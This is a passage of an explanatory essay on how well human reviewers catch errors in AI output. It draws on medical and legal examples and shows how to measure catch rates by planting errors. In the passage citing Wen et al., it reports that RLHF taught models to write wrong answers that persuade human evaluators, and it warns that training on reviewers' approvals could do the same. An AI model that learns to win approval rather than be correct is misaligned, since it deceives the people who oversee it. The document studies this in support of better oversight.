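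Examiners wrongly grant patents more often than they wrongly refuse them, because the law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless she can state a reason to refuse it. If she runs out of time, she grants it. The law firm's summary is also approved by default, since a lawyer who finds nothing wrong signs it.

### When the experts' own answers are wrong

To calculate a catch rate, someone has to know which outputs contain errors. If experts decide that, their own mistakes affect the result.

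*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished physics problems collected from specialists, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49, but the team had at first marked several of those correct answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the AI had been right in every one of these cases. A reviewer using the uncorrected solutions would have rejected correct work and recorded the rejections as caught errors.

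In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to challenge AI. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 98 of the test's 202 text-only physics questions on every attempt. The physicists blamed the model for eight of these failures and the question or its official answer for 86. In another test, on the physics of solids and liquids, they had to repair or discard 30 of 50 questions. Many of the faults were ambiguities or missing assumptions, so these figures aren't rates of wrong answers. The first audit also covered only questions that the model had failed, so it would have missed any where the model's answer matched an incorrect official answer.

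In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes how he and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from mathematics papers on the preprint site arXiv and look for counterexamples. It reported major errors, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026. The share of papers with serious mistakes is probably higher, because looking for counterexamples cannot reveal a faulty proof of a true theorem.

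For papers from August and September 2026, the figure was 1.5% (two of 137). Gehrunger thinks this is mainly because authors have started running AI checks before they post, which would mean the papers have improved. He adds that some of the papers are partly AI-generated and that a model may find errors in AI-generated arguments harder to spot, in which case the papers may only look better.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

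If two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so disagreement puts a minimum on the error rate. In Frakes and Wasserman's sample of inventions with American patents, the European patent office allowed 60%, the Japanese office allowed 64%, and both allowed 44%. The two offices therefore reached different results on 36% of the inventions. If they were answering the same question, their average error rate was at least half that, or 18%. The true minimum is lower because the two legal standards are similar but not identical, and applicants sometimes amend or abandon an application.

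High agreement between reviewers does not guarantee that they catch errors. If 10% of summaries are bad, and two lawyers each catch 60% of the bad ones and wrongly reject 10% of the good ones, they will agree on 79% of the summaries, assuming their mistakes are independent. Two lawyers who approve every summary without reading it will agree on 100% and catch no errors.

An agreement rate can also leave out the most important failures. To test their method, Zhou and colleagues had two people independently mark every error in 33 of the medical notes. The two agreed on the type of error 72% of the time, but that figure covers only the 171 errors that both had noticed. Another 158 appeared on only one person's list. Most of those were trivial, but 32 involved clinical information. Both people were looking only for errors and had an accurate transcript to compare against.

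### Are two reviewers better than one?

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 30% × 30% = 9%, so together they will catch 91%. As noted in the previous section, this benefit disappears if they miss the same errors. Most pairs fall in between, because some errors are harder for everyone to spot.

Let dᵢ be the chance that a reviewer catches error i, and d the average over all errors. If two equally good reviewers work separately, then:

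share of errors both miss = (1 − d)² + variance of dᵢ

The variance measures how much the errors differ in difficulty. It is zero if all errors are equally hard, and the pair then catches 91%. Suppose instead that a fifth of the errors are omissions that neither reviewer notices, and that each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but the variance is 0.1225, so the pair catches only 79% and the second reviewer adds nine percentage points instead of 21.

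The medical notes show something similar. The transcriptionists removed 91% of the errors they received. If the doctors had done the same, about four significant errors would have remained instead of 21. The doctors checked differently and perhaps less carefully, but their job was also harder because the transcriptionists had already removed the errors that were easiest to hear.

Double review also has drawbacks. If either reviewer can reject a summary and each wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, the pair will send back up to 19% of the good ones. Double review also takes twice the hours. If the law firm hires nobody and splits its existing time between two lawyers, each gets 80 seconds per summary. If that lowered each lawyer's catch rate from 60% to 40%, together they would catch at most 64% of errors if their misses were independent, and a gain of four percentage points hardly justifies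 a second review.

A second reviewer should catch more of the errors the first one missed if she works differently. One lawyer could compare the summary with the contract, while the other lists the contract's termination rights before opening the summary. The second lawyer has a real chance of noticing any that the summary left out.

### What catch rate should a gate assume?

An organisation that hasn't yet measured its own reviewers could start from the figures below. The ranges in the last column are judgements based on a handful of studies, most of them medical.

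| Task | What reviewers achieved | Reasonable starting assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a text against its source, as a specialist | 91% of significant errors removed (Zhou and colleagues) | 80–90% |
| Reread a familiar text before signing it | 49% of significant errors removed (Zhou and colleagues) | 40–50% |
| Find unspecified flaws in a long expert document | 25–33% of planted errors found (Godlee et al.; Schroter and colleagues) | 20–35% |
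| Notice that required information is missing | About 20% of deficiencies found (*Four Proposals*) | 20% or less |

The choice of row makes a large difference to the client. If 10% of the draft summaries are wrong and a lawyer mistakenly rejects 10% of the correct ones, catching 90% of the wrong summaries means that 1.2% of those she accepts are wrong. If she catches only 25%, 8.5% of those she accepts are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 10% with no review.

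Reviewing one contract summary can involve several rows of the table. Checking a fee against its source clause belongs in the first row, provided that the lawyer opens the contract, while noticing a missing termination right belongs in the last. The 60% catch rate assumed for her so far looks optimistic for that omission, especially since she has two minutes and forty seconds, whereas the *BMJ*'s referees spent nearly two hours on a manuscript. Seeing the AI's draft first may lower her catch rate further, as wrong AI ratings did for radiologists reading mammograms. Until the firm has tested its lawyers on real contracts at their normal pace, it should assume that they miss at least four out of five omissions.

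## What changes when the reviewer sees the AI's answer first?

When reviewers see an AI's answer before forming their own view, they often accept wrong answers and overlook things the AI has left out. In experiments, this has happened to experienced doctors and to doctors trained in the weaknesses of AI. The journal referees in the previous section did not see an AI's answer, so someone checking an AI's draft may catch a smaller share of errors than they did.

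Suppose a contract lets the client terminate on 60 days' notice, but the AI's summary gives 90 days. A lawyer who reads the contract first has to find the notice period herself. If she reads the summary first, 90 days becomes her starting point, or *anchor*. She then searches the contract for "90 days", finds the phrase in a clause about late payment, and moves on. If the summary omits another termination right in the contract, she doesn't know to search for it.

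*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) offers a similar explanation for doctors, whose judgement may be anchored by a suggested diagnosis and who may then look for features that fit it. The lawyer, though, has both accepted a wrong answer and failed to notice a missing one. Researchers have mostly tested these two mistakes separately.

### Accepting a wrong answer

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, provides the clearest estimate. In its experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

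The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
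| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate, since it gives the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists replaced with the right category. The true catch rate may be a little higher, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion but choose another wrong category. The gap between the columns is a poor measure of the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions and the correct suggestions probably raised their scores.

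The AI was also simulated. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and made 30% of the later ones wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, and no patient depended on the ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions but that the experiment can't show how large the effect is in routine screening. The effect could be smaller there because real consequences make people careful, or larger because someone who rarely sees the AI fail has less reason to doubt it.

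Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without an AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

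An expert can inspect a marked blood vessel and see that it is normal, but a category alone gives her nothing specific to inspect. That may explain why the very experienced readers resisted the false marks. However, Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes research in which doctors seemed to rely too much on an AI when it pointed to a specific area of an X-ray.

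Training in AI does not make doctors immune to automation bias either. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

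Assessors who didn't know each doctor's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss was about 28 points on each. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss may have been larger for those who read the bad advice.

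This doesn't mean that the course was useless. As Sánchez points out, the trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same harm?

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 other doctors. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist. Both groups did much worse when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy.

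About 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and another 28% were misled both times. Nothing the researchers measured about them, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled. A law firm therefore can't assume that its most senior lawyer is its safest reviewer.

If colleagues mislead reviewers just as easily, the case against AI drafts is weaker. A partner who signs summaries written by a junior lawyer already risks anchoring on them. Switching to AI drafts would not make her review worse, as long as the AI makes no more errors than the junior and its errors are no harder to spot. But the firm would still need to know how many errors the partner misses.

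Neither trial shows how much harm wrong advice does, because neither included doctors who worked without advice. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the 14-point difference combines the harm from the bad recommendations with the help from the good ones. If unaided doctors would have scored 73%, the flawed set did no harm overall and the original set was very useful. If they would have scored 85%, the whole difference came from harm done by the flawed set.

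A better trial would randomly assign doctors to three groups and give them all the same cases. One group would get no advice, another would get wrong advice labelled as an AI's, and the last would get the same wrong advice labelled as a colleague's. Comparing the AI group with the unaided group would measure the harm from the wrong advice, and comparing the AI group with the colleague group would show whether the AI label makes that harm worse.

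### Failing to notice a missing answer

The best evidence on AI omissions includes unaided readings for comparison. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham asked ten mammogram readers to assess 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the AI failed to mark a cancer in 14 cases, and that the readers' median detection rate on those cases fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

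In another 14 cases the AI marked something harmless. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, compared with 21% without it. They apparently felt able to dismiss a false mark but took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with the AI. These changes are small compared with the 32-point fall in the catch rate, so reduced searching is probably only part of the explanation. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it. The size of the fall is uncertain because the study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

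A list of possible answers can have a similar effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists. One group saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was also faulty. When other radiologists saw a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, they adopted it 25% to 31% of the time.

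Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give people a false sense that the list is complete, which makes them less likely to think of a sixth. But GPT-4 made some of its mistakes on different cases in the two formats, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) cites a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries. Reviewers rated the AI's summaries as highly as the doctors' for overall quality, although the AI's contained more errors, mostly omissions. Because a fluent summary gives no sign of what it leaves out, the paper recommends checking a draft against the source instead of reading it for plausibility.

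### What reviewers do and what they report

What reviewers say about how carefully they check AI output is a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave 639 Chinese undergraduates a 1,200-word AI-written report and asked them to mark and explain each problem. The report contained 12 planted errors: invented or misrepresented sources, logical fallacies, and conclusions that the evidence didn't support. Without AI help, the students caught 54% of them. That figure partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers had rewritten any errors that a pilot showed were much too easy or too hard to catch.

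The comparison between groups of students is more useful. Fan and Chang had randomly assigned them to different ways of working for the previous four weeks. Students who had evaluated and revised complete AI drafts caught 61% of the planted errors. Those who had written without AI caught 51%, as did those who had only accepted or rejected the AI's edits to their own drafts. Practice at reviewing whole documents therefore seems to help, while approving individual changes does not.

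Even so, some students avoided the practice. Those assigned to evaluate the AI's drafts used an average of 28% of their prompts to ask the AI to make the judgement for them, for example by asking what was wrong with a paragraph. Students' satisfaction with their own work was unrelated to how many errors they caught.

In the survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues, 56 staff at a Romanian hospital who used AI for clinical documents at least weekly said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. Nobody observed them checking, and the survey did not measure whether they caught errors. If the law firm's lawyer checks 70% of her summaries and catches 60% of the bad ones among those, she catches only 42% of all the bad ones.

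Staff who trusted AI more reported checking less of its output. Those who had come across a clinically relevant error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. A survey can't show which caused which, but it would make sense for people to check more after finding an error.

Reviewers may also follow advice they say they distrust. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. A lawyer who says she distrusts the AI may likewise sign a document that contains its mistakes.

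### Why a better AI can make review worse

If people become more careful after seeing errors, a more accurate AI gives them fewer reasons to be careful. People also tend to miss things they rarely encounter, partly because they stop searching sooner. The experiments above can't show how strong this effect is for AI output, because the AI made errors so often. It was wrong in 25% of cases in the chest X-ray experiment, 30% in the main part of the mammogram experiment and 50% for the doctors given flawed recommendations. Lijo's experiment used rare errors, but its reviewer was an AI.

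Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an economic argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that keeping people vigilant costs more as an AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the firm can't see how carefully its lawyer checks, so it pays her a bonus for each summary that turns out to be correct. Checking one takes effort that she values at $2, and she catches and fixes 60% of errors. If 10% of the drafts are wrong, checking raises her chance of a bonus by six percentage points. The bonus must then be at least $2/0.06, or about $33, to make the effort worthwhile. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, it must be at least $333. In general:

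minimum bonus = cost of checking / (p × d)

The firm would pay this bonus on almost every summary, since most would have been correct anyway. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational employer might limit its use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They also find that oversight costs less when people can predict where an AI will fail, because they can concentrate there.

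The argument is theoretical and assumes that pay depends on results. Lawyers also check because they take pride in their work and fear being sued. The firm could also reward checking more directly by planting errors and counting how many its lawyers find.

Worse review doesn't necessarily leave the client worse off. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the lawyer catches 60% of those, four in every 100 drafts contain an error she misses. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, at most one in 100 can get through, even if she stops reading. A modest improvement is riskier. If the error rate falls only to 6% and she relaxes enough to catch just 20% of the wrong drafts, 4.8 in every 100 drafts contain an error she misses, up from four.

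People and AI together can also outperform people alone despite automation bias. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. The cancers that AI finds and people would have missed can outweigh the cases in which it misleads them. A catch rate measures only how well reviewers correct the AI's errors, so an organisation also needs to know how accurate the final decisions are.

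Despite those gains, reviewers may later lose some of their own skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The patients or the season might explain some of the fall, but a loss of skill would be a serious problem for any organisation that relies on its reviewers to notice when the AI is wrong.

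Training can also make an AI's errors more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) concluded that this training had taught the models it tested to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

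In the same study, a model rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, so evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. Human approval was therefore a poor measure of correctness under both kinds of training.

These experiments used older models, so they can't show how often current ones mislead people. But a law firm could create the same problem by training the system on its lawyers' approvals. The system could then learn to write summaries that lawyers sign, whether or not the summaries are right.

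Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people used an AI to diagnose skin conditions. For people without medical training, explanations from a language model improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI explained a wrong answer convincingly, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did. This suggests that reviewers need to know enough about the subject to test an explanation. The property lawyer from the first section, checking an unfamiliar software licence, may be closer to the students.

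### Which remedies work?

**Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer** is the most direct remedy, since an answer can't anchor someone who hasn't seen it. In the skin study, both lay people and doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. But deferring less doesn't always make people more accurate. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American doctors on written cases. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own answer first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors without AI scored 75%.

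The AI in that trial was usually right, so deferring to it did little damage on average. Because the researchers didn't plant errors in its advice, their result is weak evidence of how many errors each group would have caught. The trial was also too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points.

The trial revealed a problem with asking the human first. When doctors entered their own diagnoses before the AI gave what was supposed to be an independent view, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI went first, the lists overlapped completely in only 3%. An AI that has seen the reviewer's answer may repeat it, so the law firm should keep its lawyers' notes out of the prompt.

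Judging first also uses some of the time the AI was supposed to save. The lawyer could limit the extra time by forming her own view only on the points where an omission would be serious. She might list the termination rights from the contract before she opens the summary, then check the summary's dates and fees against the contract afterwards.

A warning on every screen would help reviewers, but it wouldn't be a sufficient safeguard. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), volunteers classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. A general message about AI errors and biases also helped. Yet people who received AI support still made more errors than people who worked alone, though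 the task was easy without help, so the AI had little to offer.

Warnings about a particular answer look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the average of three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

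That is about half of the 14-point loss that Qazi and colleagues found in a similar set-up, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The researchers tested the cues together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The traffic light can help only when the other models detect the error, and a green light beside a wrong answer might make a reviewer even less careful.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch more mistakes when the AI shows the evidence for its answer. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than unaided ones and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped the radiologists spot mistakes. But when the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists with the reasoning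 followed the diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those without it (31%).

Some of the improvement probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was correct, but it disappeared when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore help doctors use good advice more than it helps them reject bad advice.

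Medical reasoning is also hard to check without redoing it. An exact quotation from the contract would be easier to check. A lawyer who sees "60 days" quoted beside a summary that gives 90 will probably notice the error, although she would still need to list the termination rights herself. The firm should then test that whole procedure with real AI drafts on the screen, since a lawyer could catch a much larger share of the errors when she can't see the AI's draft.

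## How can an organisation measure verifiability and set a threshold?

An organisation can measure verifiability by planting known errors among an AI's normal outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. It then works out whether that catch rate keeps the rate of errors left after review below a limit it set beforehand. Designing a test in which reviewers behave as they normally do takes much longer than this calculation, which takes a few minutes.

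Other industries already test reviewers by planting cases with known answers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside real patients' samples, without knowing the correct results, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for staff who review AI agents' work at AI companies. Researchers have planted flaws to test those companies' automated monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of their human reviewers.

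### Setting the limit

Suppose the law firm wants to use AI to summarise supply contracts. It first defines the task and what counts as an error. It might define a serious error as anything that could make the client overlook a right or miss a deadline, such as a wrong notice period or a missing termination right. A misspelt name in the heading would be minor. The firm needs a separate limit for each severity, because otherwise a lawyer could score well by catching every misspelling but none of the missing rights.

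The firm then decides what share of accepted summaries may still contain a serious error. Dividing the saving per AI draft by the cost of a missed error gives a crude upper limit. If a draft saves $30 and a missed error costs $6,000 on average, the AI stops paying for itself once 0.5% of accepted summaries contain a serious error (30/6,000). This assumes that hand-written summaries would contain no serious errors, so the firm should also measure how often its own lawyers make them. The client may reasonably want a lower limit, since the firm gets the saving while the client bears much of the loss.

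A limit of 0.5% sounds strict. But if the firm accepts about 850 summaries a week, roughly four wrong ones will still reach clients.

### Screening the system before testing the reviewers

Before using up its lawyers' time, the firm can run some cheap tests on the AI itself. Ahuja designed a set of these for six kinds of document work in financial services:

- extracting fixed details from fund documents
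- screening names against a list
- reconciling account balances
- classifying clients under EU investment rules
- summarising a long filing with citations
- comparing terms across several filings.

Four AI models did each task in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each answer, and to decline to answer if the document didn't support one. The third added a step in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of model, task and set-up three times and scored 5,093 answers in all.

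A combination passed the demonstration standard if it got everything right once, on one case. It passed the production standard only if it met all four criteria in the table. Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration standard, and only 32 of those passed the production standard. The last column shows why the other 25 failed, and some failed on several criteria.

| Criterion | Requirement | Failures among the 25 |
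|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 99% of answers are correct across all cases and repeats | 22 |
| Reproducibility | The same input produces the same output each time | 8 |
| Groundedness | At least 95% of cited passages appear in the source | 6 |
| Detectability | Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70 (0.5 is chance) | 15 |

Ahuja notes that running the same input three times and looking up the cited passages takes almost no effort. A single demonstration can't reveal inconsistent outputs or inaccurate citations. No combination met the production standard on either of the two tasks that used real filings, summarising and comparing. Of the tasks tested, summarising a filing is the most similar to summarising a contract.

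Ahuja then estimated how much of the output a person would need to check to keep wrong answers below 1%, if they started with the answers the AI was least confident in. A plain system states no confidence, so the reviewer has to check everything. When the AI cited its sources and stated its confidence, the reviewer would need to check 49%. Having the AI reread its work lowered this only to 44%, and took 2.3 times as long as the plain system.

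Ahuja got these figures by choosing a confidence cut-off on half the cases and testing it on the other half. The 1% limit held in 17 of 20 combinations with citations and confidence, and in 16 of 20 when the AI also reread its work. Choosing the cut-off with hindsight would have made the 49% look like 40%. A firm that calibrates and tests on the same summaries will get misleadingly good results for the same reason.

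No people took part in the study, so the 49% figure in effect depends on the reviewer catching every error in the half she checks. About 5% of the answers in that set-up were wrong. If she caught only 70% of the errors she looked at, roughly 1.6% to 2.3% of all answers would still be wrong, well over the limit. Confidence scores can help a firm choose which outputs to check, but it still needs to measure how well people check them.

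The study has other limits. The four criteria reflect one practitioner's judgement, and a script generated the documents for four of the six tasks, which made them cleaner than real ones. But the script set the right answers before generating the documents, so the answer key for those tasks should have been exact.

Even so, the key had one wrong answer, which recorded a client as meeting certain legal thresholds when the client's figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All the automated checks passed, and Ahuja found the problem only by investigating a result that looked implausible. A law firm could make a similar mistake when it decides which of its test summaries are correct.

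### Planting errors in normal work

If the system passes the screening, the firm can test its lawyers as follows:

1. A small team outside the review group collects serious mistakes that the AI has really made, including some that lawyers missed.
2. The team puts one such mistake into each of 100 drafts, all from different contracts. It also prepares 100 correct drafts, which a specialist has compared line by line with the contract.
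3. It mixes both sets into the normal queue over several weeks. The usual lawyers review them with their usual screens, deadlines and workload.
4. It records each decision, the lawyer's reason and the minutes she spent. A rejection counts as a catch only if she names the planted error.
5. It removes every planted error before a summary can reach a client.

The first 100 drafts give the catch rate (d) and the other 100 give the false rejection rate (f). The minutes show whether the lawyers worked at their normal pace.

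The Houston Forensic Science Center provides a precedent for the separate team. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre creates mock cases and submits them as if they were real, in areas that include toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Staff first studied how evidence normally reaches each section, so that the mock cases would look ordinary. The centre runs this programme in addition to the annual tests it needs for accreditation.

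### Does the law firm pass?

Suppose the firm has a better AI than the one that got 10% of summaries wrong, and a random audit of its drafts suggests that the error rate (p) is 2%. In the first test, the lawyers catch 70 of the 100 planted errors and wrongly reject five of the 100 correct drafts. The formula from the first section then gives a residual error rate of 0.006/(0.006 + 0.931), or about 0.64%, so the firm fails because the limit is 0.5%.

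Rearranging the formula gives the catch rate that the firm needs. If r is the tolerated residual error rate:

minimum d = 1 − r(1 − p)(1 − f) / [p(1 − r)]

For a limit of 0.5%, the minimum is about 77%. This is the firm's verifiability threshold for the task, and it depends heavily on the AI's error rate:

| Share of drafts with a serious error (p) | Minimum catch rate for a 0.5% limit (f = 5%) |
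|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 2% | 77% |
| 5% | 91% |
| 10% | 96% |

An error in estimating p can therefore lead the firm to the wrong decision even if it measures its lawyers perfectly.

After failing, the firm changes its procedure so that lawyers list the termination rights from the contract before they open the AI's summary. In a second test with new planted errors, they catch 85 of 100. If their true catch rate is 85% and they still wrongly reject 5% of correct drafts, the residual error rate is about 0.32%.

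But they might have been lucky. If their true catch rate were 78%, they would have had about a 5% chance of catching 85 or more. This makes 78% the one-sided 95% lower bound on their catch rate, the lowest rate reasonably consistent with the result. It is just above 77%, so the firm passes.

Requiring the lower bound to pass protects clients, but it means good reviewers can fail a small test. With 100 planted errors, the lawyers have to catch at least 84, and a group whose true catch rate is 85% would fail about a third of the time. With 400 planted errors, they would have to catch at least 321, or about 80%, and the same group would almost certainly pass.

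The calculation also assumes that the 100 results are independent. If the firm plants 20 errors and shows each to five lawyers, it has 100 results but only 20 different errors, some of which may be easy for everyone. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several AI code-review methods three times each on eight faulty files and treated each method's 24 results as independent. Two comparisons looked statistically significant, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.019. When Kwon treated the eight files as the sample instead, the p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109, both above the usual 0.05 cutoff. At the law firm, a moderate correlation of 0.3 between lawyers' results on the same error would mean that the 100 results gave only as much information as about 45 independent ones. The lower bound would then drop to about 74%, and the firm would fail.

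A high overall catch rate can also hide a low rate for one kind of error. The lawyers might have caught 68 of 70 misstated terms but only 17 of 30 omissions, which is 57%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Human reviewers also struggle with omissions, so the firm should plant enough of them to calculate a separate catch rate.

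### Catching more errors by rejecting more work

A reviewer can raise her catch rate simply by rejecting more summaries. An astrophysics experiment shows how large this effect can be. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes AI agents that write software tools to analyse X-ray observations. Each new tool goes through automatic checks and then review by an AI model from a different company. To test these safeguards, Zhou planted 65 defects, such as invented values and results with the wrong sign, and submitted 69 changes with no planted defect.

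The automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects and let all 69 clean changes through. The AI reviewer then rejected 46 of the remaining 47 defects, a catch rate of 98%, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 clean changes, or 58%. If the law firm's lawyers had these rates, only about 0.1% of accepted summaries would contain a serious error, but the lawyers would send back more than 500 correct summaries a week. The firm therefore needs a limit on false rejections too.

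Zhou tried eight AI models as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 clean changes. Zhou chose the model that caught the most defects, even though it also rejected the most clean changes. This was reasonable, because a false rejection only meant another review and the loss of one of the agents' five attempts. But in some trials the agents used all five attempts without getting a tool approved.

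The best balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that check other AIs' work, recommends adding the harm from misses to the harm from false alarms. Giving the checkers a detailed record of how the work was done reduced their misses from 1.4% to zero but increased false alarms from 39% to 60%. If half of 1,000 items are flawed, the checkers catch seven more flaws but raise 105 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra flaw caught. If only 2% are flawed, as at the law firm, they raise about 735 more false alarms for each extra flaw caught.

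The firm should also read the reasons for each rejection before it calculates either rate. Most of the clean changes that Zhou's strictest reviewers rejected had real weaknesses, usually in their tests, so some of those "false" rejections were fair criticism. A reviewer may also reject a defective change for a reason unrelated to the planted defect, and that rejection should not count as a catch. The main reviewer named the actual defect in 44 of the 46 defective changes it rejected.

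Results can also change from one run to the next. The reviewer caught the one defect it had missed in both of two later runs that Zhou made with a different automatic check switched off.

### How the test can mislead

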